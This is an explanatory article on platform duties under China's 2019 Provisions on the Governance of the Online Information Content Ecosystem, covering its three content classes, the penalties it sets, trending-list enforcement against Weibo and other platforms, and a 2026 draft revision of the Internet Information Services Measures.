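# Platform duties under China's 2019 Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem

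## What the 2019 Provisions are and how they sort content

The Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem (网络信息内容生态治理规定, "the 2019 Provisions") are a Chinese regulation on what people may publish online and how internet companies must handle it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator of online content, issued them on 15 December 2019 as its Order No. 5, and they took effect on 1 March 2020. They have 42 articles in eight chapters. Chapter 3 (Articles 8 to 17) covers online platforms, with clauses on illegal material, home screens, recommendation algorithms, advertising and complaints.

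Article 2 defines the "governance" in the title as work by government, companies, society and internet users to promote "positive energy" (正能量), the official term for uplifting content that serves the Communist Party's goals, and to deal with illegal and undesirable information. According to China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, older propaganda policy already called for news organisations to emphasise the positive, but generally didn't define what that meant. The 2019 Provisions list what to promote, and they address society at large as well as the press.

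### Issue, legal basis and rank

The CAC opened a public consultation on a draft on 10 September 2019, according to Xinhua's *Internet watchdog solicits public opinion on draft internet management regulation* (2019). The draft had a different name, which MLex's *New Chinese rules on Internet content published for consultation* (2019) translated as Regulations on Internet Ecosystem Governance. The CAC approved the final text at an internal meeting, its director Zhuang Rongwen signed the order on 15 December, and the CAC published it on 20 December. China Media Project compared the draft with the final version and found few substantive changes, apart from the removal of a stated range of fines.

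Article 1 of the CAC's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019) bases the Provisions on the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law, the Internet Information Services Measures (互联网信息服务管理办法) and "other laws and administrative regulations". The first two are laws, and the third is a set of rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, in effect since 2000. Article 13 of the Measures, in DigiChina's English version, *Internet Information Service Management Measures*, already required service providers to guarantee that the information they provide is lawful.

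The 2019 Provisions belong to the lowest-ranking class of these instruments. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on Ecological Governance of Network Information (2019)* classes them as a "departmental rule" (部门规章), which one department of the central government makes on its own authority. The closest equivalent elsewhere is a regulation that a government agency writes under statutory powers. The ranking comes from the Legislation Law, whose current text is the National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国立法法* (2023). Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee pass, rank above administrative regulations, which the State Council makes, and both rank above departmental rules (Article 99). Rules by different departments have equal rank (Article 102). If two conflict on the same matter, the State Council decides between them, and it can also change or annul any departmental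 rule it finds inappropriate (Articles 106 and 108).

Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may only make rules that carry out a law or an act of the State Council, and it may not add to anyone's obligations or reduce anyone's rights without a basis in one of these. Every platform duty in the 2019 Provisions therefore needs such a basis. Article 1 of the Provisions supplies it only in general terms, without matching individual duties to provisions of the older instruments. It does not show, for example, which higher provision supports the duty to prepare an annual report.

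The CAC is now trying to write part of this material into a higher-ranking regulation, the State Council's Internet Information Services Measures. CCTV News, in *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), reported on the draft revision, which the CAC (2026) released for a second round of public comment on 3 July. Articles 23 to 25 would adopt the same three classes of content: what the state encourages, what it forbids, and what providers should prevent and resist. The draft mentions only a few kinds of undesirable information, including the hyping of major policies, emergencies and big criminal cases, while the 2019 Provisions list nine. Comments closed on 2 August, but the revision is not in force. On 1 December 2026, Zhuang Rongwen still listed it among the work ahead in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), an article for the Party journal Qiushi. Zhuang signed the 2019 order, still runs the CAC and is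 also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

### Producers, platforms and users

The 2019 Provisions address three main groups, defined in Article 41. A producer is any organisation or individual that makes, copies or publishes online content. A user is any organisation or individual that uses an online content service. A platform (网络信息内容服务平台) is any provider of a service that spreads online information content. The Provisions also have chapters for industry associations and regulators, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology Goes Into Effect* notes.

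The groups overlap. Someone who comments on a video is both using a service and publishing content, and a platform that commissions its own articles is also a producer. China Media Project says that "producer" can cover a great deal on interactive media, where the line between making and consuming content is blurred. In a commentary that appeared with a Japanese translation in Yamamoto (2021), *ネットワーク情報コンテンツ環境ガバナンス規定*, Wu Jinchao considers the inclusion of private individuals alongside organisations a distinguishing feature of the regulation.

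"Platform" is wider still than the English word suggests. The definition has no minimum size and no requirement that users upload anything. How far it reaches is easiest to see from Article 11, where the CAC goes through the kinds of service on which platforms have prominent places to manage. Some are the obvious ones:

- news services, blogs and microblogs, forums, and audio and video services
- search engines, browsers and website directories
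- online games, animation and digital reading
- shopping sites, and platforms for everyday services or for sharing knowledge
- app stores, and the apps that come installed on a new phone

Article 11 also covers input methods, the software that turns typed letters into Chinese characters. It lists the words an input method suggests as the user types, its pop-ups and its decorative skins. The last item on the list covers any other spot in a product or service that readily catches users' attention. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, classifies the 2019 Provisions under platforms for user-generated content. That category is too narrow, because Article 11 applies to an online shop's home page and a browser's start page even if they contain nothing written by users.

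### Three classes of content

The CAC wrote the content lists in Chapter 2 (Articles 5, 6 and 7) for producers, but it also relied on them when it set the duties of platforms, and the platform chapter refers to them by article number.

Article 5 lists seven kinds of encouraged content. The first is content that promotes Xi Jinping Thought. Others include content that shows the highlights of economic and social development or helps Chinese culture gain influence abroad. Much of the list is political, but the fifth kind is closer to public information. It covers content that responds to social concerns, clears up doubts and helps people reach a consensus.

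Article 6 lists eleven kinds of illegal information that producers may not make, copy or publish. They include pornography, defamation, and content that opposes the basic principles of the constitution, leaks state secrets, incites ethnic hatred, or spreads rumours that disturb the economic or social order. Most of the list was familiar, but when Wu compared it with the Cybersecurity Law and an older list of banned content, the fourth item stood out as new. It covers distorting or mocking the deeds of "heroes and martyrs", and Wu traces it to an April 2018 law that protects their reputation.

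In Article 7, the CAC lists nine kinds of undesirable information (不良信息), including headlines that exaggerate and badly misrepresent the article, hyped gossip and scandal, "improper" comment on disasters, sexual innuendo, gore, and content that might lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour. It uses the word "illegal" for the Article 6 list but not for this one, so content can be undesirable and still lawful. The category is hard to follow in English versions. One translation, *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), translates 不良 as "harmful" in Article 2, "adverse" in Article 7 and "unhealthy" in Article 20.

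Each list ends with an open item, but some are more open than others. Article 6 ends with other content that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, so this item can grow only when a higher authority bans something. Article 5 ends with "other" content that shows taste and responsibility, praises truth, goodness and beauty, or promotes unity and stability. The same English translation omits the word "other", which makes the list look closed. Article 7 ends with other content that has a bad influence on the online ecosystem, and it doesn't refer to any law that would limit this item. Wu singles it out as vague because people will judge bad influence differently and nobody has defined the standard.

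That criticism is hard to answer. An unnamed CAC official, quoted by China Media Project from a December 2019 interview, said the new rules made clear the concrete scope of all three classes. This is partly true of the numbered examples. A platform can write a house rule about misleading headlines, but not about "bad influence" without guessing what the regulator will think later. The lists can also conflict. A careful article about an official's misconduct might count as responding to social concerns, which Article 5 encourages, or as hyping a scandal, which falls under Article 7, and the text has no rule for choosing between them. Much of what people post, such as recipes or football results, does not obviously belong in any class.

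### Should, must not, is encouraged to

What a platform has to do with each class depends on the verb, and the Chinese text uses three.

应当 creates a duty. It is binding in Chinese legal drafting, so translators usually write "shall" rather than the literal "should". 不得 means "must not" and creates a ban. 鼓励 means "encourages", and the clauses on platforms use it to encourage the platform itself to do something. On its face it creates no duty, and the articles on penalties are consistent with that reading because they set no penalty for failing to do what a clause merely encourages.

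This difference can be lost in English. The translation with the three words for "undesirable" renders the verbs in Chapter 3 carefully, but in Articles 26 and 27 it says industry associations "shall be encouraged" where the Chinese has only 鼓励 ("encourage"). A reader skimming for "shall" would count two duties that do not exist. Summaries carry a greater risk. A sentence such as "platforms must promote Party ideology and remove vulgar content" turns an encouragement into an order and hides how the CAC worded the rule on vulgar content.

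Under Article 10, platforms must not spread illegal information and should "prevent and resist" (防范和抵制) undesirable information. The second duty requires effort, not a guarantee that no undesirable information will appear. The rule is stricter in the prominent places covered by Article 11, such as a trending list, where platforms must not show undesirable information at all. Suppose a platform receives three posts: one leaks a state secret, one has a wildly exaggerated headline, and one celebrates a new railway. The platform must not spread the first. It should act against the second anywhere on the service and must keep it out of the prominent places. It is encouraged to give the third a good position in those places.

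Once a platform finds illegal or undesirable information, it should in both cases deal with the material immediately as the law requires, keep records and report to the authorities.

Seven of the ten articles in Chapter 3 use only "should". Articles 10 and 11 each combine two verbs, and Article 13, on products for minors, contains only encouragement.

| Article | Subject | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Primary responsibility (主体责任) for managing the content on the service | should |
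| 9 | Internal rules and systems, a person in charge, trained staff | should |
| 10 | Spreading illegal information | must not |
| | Preventing and resisting undesirable information; handling, recording and reporting both classes | should |
| 11 | Showing encouraged content in prominent places | is encouraged to |
| | Showing undesirable information in those places | must not |
| 12 | Personalised recommendation: the model, manual intervention and user choice | should |
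| 13 | Modes, products and services suitable for minors | is encouraged to |
| 14 | Checking advertising space and advertisements | should |
| 15 | Public rules, user agreements and a credit system for accounts | should |
| 16 | Channels for complaints and reports, with replies on the outcome | should |
| 17 | Annual report on content governance | should |

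## Primary responsibility, internal controls and penalties

Article 8, the first and most general article on platform duties in Chapter 3 of the 2019 Provisions, says a platform should fulfil its primary responsibility (主体责任) for managing content, strengthen governance on its own service and foster a healthy online culture. Primary responsibility means that the company running a service must manage what appears on it without waiting for a regulator or an injured person to report a problem. Article 8 does not define the term, but the articles that follow give more detail.

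The wording matches Communist Party policy. In autumn 2019, shortly before the CAC issued the Provisions, the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on modernising China's governance at its Fourth Plenum. Wu quotes a passage from the decision that calls for putting into effect internet companies' primary responsibility for managing information. The principle was older. The media scholar Jufang Wang, in *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, traces the underlying requirement to the State Council's Measures of 2000, which required service providers to monitor for illegal content and stop it as soon as they detected it. Xi Jinping spoke of companies' primary responsibility in 2016, and Wang finds it in every relevant regulation since 2017.

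### How it differs from liability after notice

In China, a platform has to look for illegal posts itself, so a lack of complaints is a poor defense to the regulator. In the European Union, by contrast, a platform is generally not liable for a user's illegal post if it takes the post down once it knows about it, and EU law rules out a general duty to monitor what users publish.

Some researchers therefore describe the Chinese system as strict liability, meaning liability regardless of what the platform knew. Wang considers the label misleading because it fits only the platform's relations with the government. Claims by injured people fall under a notice rule in China's Civil Code. A person defamed by a post can send the platform a notice with initial evidence and their real identity. The platform must promptly pass the notice to the post's author and take the necessary measures. If it doesn't,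 it shares liability for the additional harm. It is also jointly liable if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing. A platform can therefore avoid civil liability for a defamatory post and still be penalized by the CAC.

The Provisions are not entirely clear on whether a platform must know about illegal information to be liable to the regulator. Article 10 flatly bans platforms from spreading such information, but the duty to act begins when the platform discovers it (发现). A platform that misses one post among millions has arguably broken the ban without breaching the duty to act. Article 9 narrows the gap between the two, because a platform that doesn't look for illegal information breaches a separate duty.

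### Rules, systems and staff

Article 9 tells each platform to write detailed governance rules for its own service and to maintain systems for:

- user registration and account management
- review of posts and comments
- management of pages and their layout
- real-time patrol (实时巡查), the continuous checking of content on the service
- emergencies
- rumours, and information linked to organised illegal business online

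The CAC leaves the methods to the platform. Article 9 does not specify whether someone must review a post before it appears, how quickly patrols should catch problems or how much of the work platforms may automate. Other rules add some detail. For example, users must register with their real identities before they can post, and Wang notes that platforms check these through phone numbers, identity cards and other methods.

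A platform must also put someone in charge of content governance. The Provisions set no rank, qualifications or personal penalty for this person, but the platform's annual report must cover their performance. News services, including social media platforms that carry news, also need an editor-in-chief, who is ultimately responsible for the content.

Article 9 also requires platforms to have other professional staff suited to the scope of their business and the scale of their service, and to provide training and assessment. It sets no staffing ratio, such as one reviewer for a given number of users or posts, so a hobby forum doesn't have to meet a quota written for a giant like Weibo, China's main microblogging service. But without a ratio, a platform can't be sure in advance that it has hired enough people, and may find out that it hasn't only after something has gone wrong.

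According to Wang, platforms have to sort accounts by factors such as subject and number of followers, and apply stricter monitoring to those that cover politics. Executives Wang interviewed between 2017 and 2022 said that platforms generally don't moderate content from media organisations and government accounts, although keyword filters and user complaints still apply.

### One illegal post, step by step

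Suppose a user of a video site posts an advertisement for an illegal betting ring. Gambling content is illegal information under Article 6. Once the site discovers the post, whether through its own review or patrol or through a complaint, it has four duties under Articles 10 and 34.

1. **Act immediately.** The site must deal with the post as the law requires. Article 34 adds that it should remove the illegal content promptly.
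2. **Keep a record.** The Provisions set no retention period. Wang cites a minimum of 60 days for user records under the 2000 Measures and six months under separate rules for microblogs.
3. **Report to the authorities.** Article 10 has no threshold, form or deadline for this.
4. **Sanction the account.** Article 34 lists a warning with an order to correct, limits on functions, a suspension of updates and closure of the account. It doesn't say which offence deserves which measure.

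Read literally, the reporting duty is very broad, because it also covers undesirable information such as misleading headlines. In his December 2026 article for Qiushi, Zhuang wrote that 828 million illegal and undesirable items were removed and 170 million accounts dealt with in CAC campaigns during the 2021–2025 five-year plan. It would be hard for anyone to read individual reports on that many cases.

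Article 34 covers only illegal information. If the post had been merely undesirable, the site would still have to act on it, keep a record and report it under Article 10, but it would need another basis, such as the user agreement, for sanctioning the account.

The Provisions do not give account holders a specific right to an explanation or an appeal. Article 22 offers some protection by forbidding platforms to delete or otherwise manipulate information in order to harm others' lawful rights or make illegal gains. However, a platform that removes too much out of caution would not obviously breach it.

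### Minors, advertising, complaints and reports

Article 13 only encourages platforms to offer modes, products and services for minors, although Hunton's English summary presents the products as a requirement. Later rules can be stricter. For example, Wang describes a February 2021 guideline under which livestreaming platforms should develop a minors' mode and block content harmful to young users.

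Under Article 14, platforms should check the advertising spaces they set up and the advertisements that appear on their service, and deal with illegal advertisements.

Article 15 requires platforms to have public rules and a user agreement that makes users' rights and duties clear. Platforms must also rate each account's trustworthiness (its "credit") and provide services accordingly. Wang explains that if a user posts illegal or undesirable content, the platform should lower the rating and limit what the account can do. Serious offenders go on a blacklist, and the platform may close their accounts and stop them from registering again. The Provisions do not set a scale for the ratings.

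Article 16 requires platforms to provide a convenient and prominent place for complaints and reports. They should handle these promptly and give feedback on the result. Wang cites the article for a duty to link to the CAC's reporting centre, but the text doesn't mention such a duty.

The annual report under Article 17 should cover the platform's governance work, the performance of the person in charge and how the public rates the platform. The article does not specify a recipient or require publication. Wu infers that the reports go to cyberspace offices, because under Article 33 those offices regularly evaluate platforms in their area.

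### Supervision and penalties

Cyberspace offices at every level inspect how platforms fulfil their primary responsibility and carry out special inspections where they find problems (Article 31). Platforms must cooperate with these inspections. The offices also keep a register of each platform's violations (Article 32).

The penalties depend on which duty the platform has breached:

| Duty | Penalty clause | Sanction |
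|---|---|---|
| Primary responsibility (Article 8) | None specific | None specific |
| Internal rules, systems and staff (Article 9) | Article 37 | Summons, warning and order to correct by a deadline. If the platform refuses or the case is serious: suspension of updates and action under other laws |
| Illegal and undesirable information (Article 10) | Article 35 | Action under the Cybersecurity Law, the 2000 Measures and other laws |
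| Showing encouraged content in key positions (Article 11, first paragraph) | None specific | None specific |
| Keeping undesirable information out of key positions (Article 11, second paragraph) | Article 36 | Same as for Article 9 |
| Personalised recommendation (Article 12) | Article 37 | Same as for Article 9 |
| Products for minors (Article 13) | None specific | None specific |
| Advertising checks (Article 14) | Article 38 | Action under other laws |
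| Public rules and account credit, complaints, annual report (Articles 15, 16 and 17) | Article 37 | Same as for Article 9 |
| Cooperating with inspections (Article 31) | Article 35 | Same as for Article 10 |
| Serious breaches of the Provisions | Article 39 | Limits on providing online services, limits on online activity, or a ban from the industry |

For six of the ten articles in the platform chapter, the first response is a summons (约谈), a warning and an order to correct the problem. At a summons, officials call in a platform's executives, tell them what is wrong and require them to fix it. Cyberspace offices in larger cities and at higher levels of government can do this. If this fails, they can order the platform to stop updating its content, which could be very costly for a news app or social network. Any heavier penalty comes from other legislation. Article 40 confirms that civil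 and criminal liability may also apply, but Wang finds that prosecutions of platform executives are rare.

The September 2019 draft set fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious content violations, China Media Project reported. The CAC dropped these fines, and the final text contains no amounts, perhaps because of its low legal rank.

The deletion probably changed little for platforms. Wang, writing before the latest amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, put the highest fine for a content violation at 500,000 yuan, the same as the draft's maximum. Regulators could still fine a platform repeatedly. From January to November 2021 they fined Weibo 44 times, for a total of 14.3 million yuan (about $2.2 million), an average of about 325,000 yuan per fine. Platforms can challenge such decisions in court but seldom do, which Wang attributes to the government's far greater power, including its ability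 to revoke a licence.

### Heavier liability under the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment's changes to liability matter more for the duties in the 2019 Provisions than its new article on artificial intelligence, which Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* and Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* both highlight.

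Fang Yu (2026), an adviser at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, writes in *迈入"智能时代"新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* that the amendments to the Cybersecurity Law increase platforms' liability in two areas, patrolling for banned content and cooperating with regulators. These closely match the two duties in Article 35 of the Provisions. Because Article 35 cites the Cybersecurity Law, the heavier liability should apply to platforms even though the CAC has not amended the Provisions. Fang gives a figure only for operators of critical information infrastructure, whose maximum fine rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan.

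The amendments' effect on undesirable information, which is lawful, is less clear. Article 35 covers every breach of Article 10, but the CAC can impose a penalty only if the higher legislation contains one that applies.

### The July 2026 draft Measures

The draft revision of the State Council's Internet Information Services Measures would give many of these duties a firmer basis. It would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94 and bring together obligations from dozens of narrower rules, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). In *China Legal Update*, Iteya, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), lawyers at a Japanese firm, likewise see much of the draft as existing regulation moved into the basic framework for online services.

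Article 18 of the CAC's draft most closely matches Article 9. It requires systems for registration, accounts, publishing, patrols and emergencies, and adds "content orientation", or steering content in the right direction. Staff and technical capacity must suit the scale and nature of the service, but the draft again sets no ratio. Under draft Article 12, people who work in online information services should keep to the correct political direction, and companies should strengthen training, particularly for content reviewers.

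Draft Article 23 would remain an encouragement, and it extends to users as well as service providers. The treatment of undesirable information would become stricter. Draft Article 25 keeps the ban on showing it in key positions. Under draft Article 27, a provider that discovers illegal or undesirable information must immediately stop transmitting it and take measures such as deleting or blocking it, limiting an account's functions and earnings, or closing the account. The provider must also keep records and report to the authorities. Under the 2019 text, providers need only take unspecified measures "as the law requires" against undesirable information. For messaging and app download services, the draft duty begins when they know of a user's violation.

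The draft's later articles include a section on "intelligent information services". According to the official summary published by Yicai, the draft would bar companies from forcing people to use such services and from using algorithms to disrupt online public opinion or evade supervision. It would also create a blacklist for serious offenders and allow regulators to restrict account functions or stop a service from registering new users. The summary gives no fine amounts. Article 39 of the 2019 Provisions already provides for industry bans, but legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng told CCTV News that the draft would raise this kind of sanction to the level of an administrative regulation. He expects this change to help against offenders who return under a new company name.

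Another scholar in the same report, Wang Limei, said the draft would push platforms to invest in content review instead of relying on "safe harbour" rules, which protect a platform that acts after notice. That is the draft's likely effect on platforms' dealings with regulators, but the Civil Code's notice rule would still apply because a law outranks a State Council regulation. The draft has not yet been adopted.

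In his December article for Qiushi, Zhuang called platforms the first checkpoint in content governance. He wrote that the tendency of some to put traffic before responsibility (重流量、轻责任) had not been fully reversed, and that they needed to become more able and willing to act on their own initiative. He named no companies and did not measure the problem, and he was arguing for stronger rules at the time. Still, it is a frank assessment from the official who signed the Provisions almost seven years earlier. Fines like those Weibo received in 2021 were probably too small to outweigh the value of traffic to a large platform, and the heavier liability under the Cybersecurity Law had been in force for only eleven months when he wrote.

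## What may appear on home screens, trending lists and pop-ups

Article 11 of the 2019 Provisions covers what the CAC calls "key positions" (重点环节): home screens, trending lists, pop-ups and other prominent places where users see content they did not look for.

### The two paragraphs of Article 11

In the first paragraph, the CAC encourages platforms to keep to "mainstream values" (主流价值), improve how they recommend content, manage their pages better and actively show encouraged content in key positions. In the Chinese text, the single verb 鼓励 ("encourage") governs all four. In official usage, mainstream values are those that the Communist Party and the state endorse, but the Provisions do not define the term. The second paragraph bans platforms from showing undesirable information in the same places.

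Only the ban carries a penalty, because Article 36 applies only to the second paragraph of Article 11. A video app could fill its home screen with cooking and football, show no Party news there and still comply with Article 11.

The clause on promoting Party content in the 2019 Provisions is voluntary, so the common summary that platforms must promote it is wrong. News coverage was unclear on this from the start. Yamamoto quotes a dispatch by the Japanese news agency Kyodo from 21 December 2019, the day after the Provisions were published. It described the regulation as tightening control so that what companies and individuals post follows Xi Jinping's ideas and Party policy. That is a fair account of the CAC's aim, but it does not make clear that promotion is voluntary.

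The summary is more accurate for services that use recommendation algorithms. Since 1 March 2022, these services have also had to follow the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated in Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). Under those provisions' own Article 11, services "should" show content in line with mainstream values on home screens, trending searches and pop-ups.

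The 2019 Provisions create a middle category of content that may stay online but may not be displayed prominently. For example, sexual innuendo is undesirable information, so an online shop that sells a T-shirt with a sexual joke on it must keep the shirt off its home page. The Provisions don't ban the shirt outright from the rest of the site, where only the general duties in Article 10 apply.

The ban in Article 11 is also stricter than the general duty to deal with undesirable information, because the general duty begins only when the platform discovers the information and the ban has no such condition. Weibo's trending list ranks hashtags by user behaviour and updates every minute, according to Caixin Global (2020). To be sure of complying, the company has to check each entry before it reaches the list.

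### The thirteen groups of key positions

The CAC sorted the key positions mostly by type of service:

| Group | Service | Key positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | News | First screen of the home page, pop-ups, pages with important news |
| 2 | Public accounts, which publish to followers | Featured items, trending searches |
| 3 | Blogs and microblogs | Popular recommendations, rankings, pop-ups, location-based sections |
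| 4 | Search engines | Trending search terms and images, default searches |
| 5 | Forums and communities | First screen of the home page, rankings, pop-ups |
| 6 | Audio and video | First screen of the home page, "discover" pages, featured items, rankings, pop-ups |
| 7 | Website directories, browsers and input methods | First screen of the home page, rankings, skins, suggested words, pop-ups |
| 8 | Digital reading, games and animation | First screen of the home page, featured items, rankings, pop-ups |
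| 9 | Everyday services and knowledge sharing | First screen of the home page, popular recommendations, pop-ups |
| 10 | Online shopping | First screen of the home page, recommendation area |
| 11 | App stores, preinstalled apps and built-in content services | First screen, recommendation area |
| 12 | Services for minors | Columns, sections and products made specifically for them |
| 13 | Any product or service | Any other prominent place likely to catch users' attention |

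Some of these places contain nothing users have posted. A default search, for example, is the term that appears in the search box before anyone types. A company could breach Article 11 with a suggestion its own software produced.

Group 12 is broader than the rest because it covers entire products. Article 13 encourages platforms to develop products for minors but does not require them to. A platform that does so must keep undesirable information out of the whole product, including parts that few children open.

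Group 13 is a catch-all for other conspicuous places. It would probably cover a banner on the start screen of a smart television, although the CAC doesn't mention televisions. A redesign that makes an ordinary part of an app conspicuous can therefore turn it into a key position.

Pop-ups appear in seven of the thirteen groups, and the CAC later proposed separate rules for them. Liu Juexi, Gui Lin and Tong Xin, of the law firm Han Kun, describe the March 2022 draft, which would give every service that pushes pop-ups primary responsibility for their content. They cite a survey by Jiangsu province's consumer council in which 78% of consumers had encountered pop-ups. Some of the pop-ups contained illegal content or offered no obvious way to close them.

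### Weibo's suspensions in 2018 and 2020

Regulators were policing trending lists before the Provisions existed. *Sina Weibo closes 'hot' lists after rebuke* (Luo, 2018) reported that the CAC's Beijing office ordered Weibo on 27 January 2018 to suspend several of its rankings for a week. The office accused the company of promoting improper material that users had uploaded, including pornography and ethnic discrimination. Weibo had more than 360 million monthly users at the time, and many of them followed the news through these lists.

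The rankings of top searches, hot topics and trending celebrities went offline. The next day Weibo banned 38 popular search terms and hashtags that it suspected someone had paid to push up the list, according to The China Project's *Sina Weibo denounced for manipulation of trending topics and inadequate censorship* (2018). Most were celebrities' names.

When the trending function returned a week later, it had a new section called "New Era", named after a phrase Xi had used at the previous Party congress. Caixin Global's *Weibo Raises Patriotic Flag After Crackdown* (2018) described the section's contents as pro-government news and noted that several other platforms had added patriotic features after official criticism. State broadcaster CGTN's *Sina Weibo re-introduces suspended portals after revamp* said the section highlighted China's achievements and current domestic news.

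Weibo also put state media above the ranking. On the Monday after the relaunch, an article on rural revitalisation appeared on top of the list, according to South China Morning Post's *Microblogging site Weibo reveals big changes after government rebuke*. One user complained that the list was back but wasn't much fun anymore.

Weibo's relaunched list anticipated both paragraphs of Article 11 by removing disfavoured material and displaying approved material prominently. According to press reports, the order required only the suspension and a clean-up, so Weibo may have added the "New Era" section to regain the regulator's trust. The CAC's later decision to "encourage" such displays is consistent with this, since a company under pressure may do more than the rules require.

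Weibo had to suspend its trending list for another week in June 2020, three months after the Provisions took effect. Mowbray (2020), in *Web Regulator Slams Weibo for 'Disturbing Online Order'*, reported that the CAC also told its Beijing office to fine the company. In its notice, the CAC accused Weibo of interfering with online communications and spreading illegal information, but gave few details beyond an incident involving a person surnamed Jiang. Many users thought this referred to viral posts about an alleged affair of Jiang Fan, an Alibaba executive, and suspected Weibo of suppressing them.

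### The September 2025 cases

In less than two weeks in September 2025, the CAC penalized five platforms over their trending lists. The first was Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app known in English as RedNote, on 11 September. The CAC found that the app had often placed celebrity updates and trivial terms in prominent positions on its list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued preliminary findings following investigation into Xiaohongshu platform*. The CAC cited the 2019 Provisions and had its Shanghai office impose the sanctions.

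The CAC's actions against Weibo and the short-video platform Kuaishou followed on 20 September, both through its Beijing office. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Weibo was accused of placing large numbers of entries hyping celebrities' personal updates and trivia high on its main list. Kuaishou was accused of showing clusters of similar entries, which the CAC considered a sign of "pan-entertainment" (泛娱乐化), the tendency to let entertainment crowd out everything else. English versions of the two notices, in Deep News' *Cyberspace Regulators Take Legal Action Against Weibo Platform for Disrupting Online Ecosystem* (2025) and *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case* (2025), cite the 2019 Provisions as the main legal basis.

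On 23 September the CAC acted against Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, and UC, a browser owned by Alibaba. *China's cyberspace regulator penalizes Toutiao for presenting 'harmful information'* (Jiang, 2025) reported that Toutiao had shown "harmful information" on its main list and pinned related topics to the top of web pages. The CAC's notice did not identify the topics.

Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba's Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that the CAC accused UC of letting "non-authoritative sources and non-mainstream media" flood its trending list with entries about extremely sensitive cases. Some of the content involved cyberbullying and the privacy of minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued order against UC platform over harmful content* records that the Guangdong office handled the case,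 again under the 2019 Provisions.

English reports make the charges sound more serious than they were by using "harmful", "negative" and "inappropriate" where the CAC's term is 不良 ("undesirable").

The sanctions closely matched the first stage of Article 36, which consists of a summons, a warning and an order to correct the problem by a deadline. The CAC's offices did not go on to the second stage and suspend any list. Weibo was therefore punished less severely than in 2018 or 2020, despite its record.

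The CAC also demanded strict treatment of the people responsible, which in Toutiao's case meant that the company had to hold its own staff to account. This went beyond Article 36, which has no sanction for individuals. The demand may be based on one of the other regulations that the notices cited without naming.

The platforms publicly accepted the penalties. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reported that Weibo would set up a task force, upgrade its algorithms, improve its complaint channels and highlight topics of public value instead of celebrity trivia. Kuaishou promised tighter content governance and a more varied list. Toutiao also announced a task force and said it would do more against malicious trolling.

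Weibo promised more than the ban in the second paragraph of Article 11 required, which was only to take undesirable entries off the list. It also promised, much as it had in 2018, to highlight worthier topics, which the first paragraph only encourages. Zhuang used similarly soft language in his December 2026 article, writing that regulators should "guide" platforms to play a larger part in spreading positive energy.

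There is little evidence of similar cases in 2026. A Jiaozuo news site dates the Xinhua report on Weibo and Kuaishou 20 September 2026, but the wording matches the 2025 notices, so it is probably a reprint. In May 2026 the CAC began a campaign on short-video labels, after creators had passed off staged scenes as real, such as a single father delivering meals with his child. According to the CAC's notice of 10 July, the main platforms removed more than 241,000 videos in about two months and added or corrected labels about 1.275 million times. Local offices summoned some smaller platforms that had not enforced the labelling rules. The notice does not mention trending lists.

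### Does celebrity trivia count as undesirable information?

The CAC called the celebrity entries undesirable information without saying which of the nine items in Article 7 they fell under. The obvious candidate is the second, on hyping 绯闻 (gossip about love affairs), 丑闻 (scandals) and 劣迹 (misdeeds). English versions often translate 绯闻 as just "gossip", which makes the item seem broader than it is. A rumour that an actor is cheating on his wife clearly fits, but a photograph of his new haircut doesn't.

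Article 7's item on hyping scandals could be read to cover celebrity trivia. It ends with 等 ("and so on"), so it can include similar things, and the CAC's notices use the same verb for "hype" (炒作) as Article 7. But a celebrity's haircut has little in common with a scandal except that both involve someone famous. The seventh item, on promoting vulgar content, might also apply, though most celebrity trivia isn't vulgar.

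The remaining item, a catch-all for other content with a bad influence on the online ecosystem, fits the trivia best. Its wording closely resembles the notices' usual charge of damaging the online ecosystem. Wu Jinchao criticised this item for having no defined standard.

Even the catch-all fits poorly. The CAC complained that "large numbers" of entries appeared in clusters high on the list, but Article 7 classifies individual pieces of content, and Article 11 does not limit how much entertainment a list may contain. If a single entry about a haircut is undesirable, Weibo must keep it off the list even when it is the only one of its kind. Weibo must also record the underlying post and report it to the authorities under Article 10, which seems absurd. But if one such entry is harmless, it is hard to see how thirty of them breach a ban on undesirable information. A rule on the mix of topics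 would have suited these cases better.

In the UC case, the more serious entries arguably belonged under Article 10 and its heavier penalties, because violations of privacy are illegal information under Article 6. Article 7 also doesn't mention "non-authoritative" sources. The July 2026 draft Measures would give the CAC a clearer basis for at least part of the charge against UC, because they mention the hyping of big criminal cases.

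### Vague terms and manufactured attention

In an early dispatch quoted by Yamamoto, Kyodo warned that the rules' loose definitions could make a wide range of content punishable, depending on how the Party and government interpreted them. Yamamoto notes that people in Japan also call for limits on abuse of free expression online. In his view, though, individuals in Japan judge for themselves whether information is good or bad, while in China the Party and government decide and block what they consider negative.

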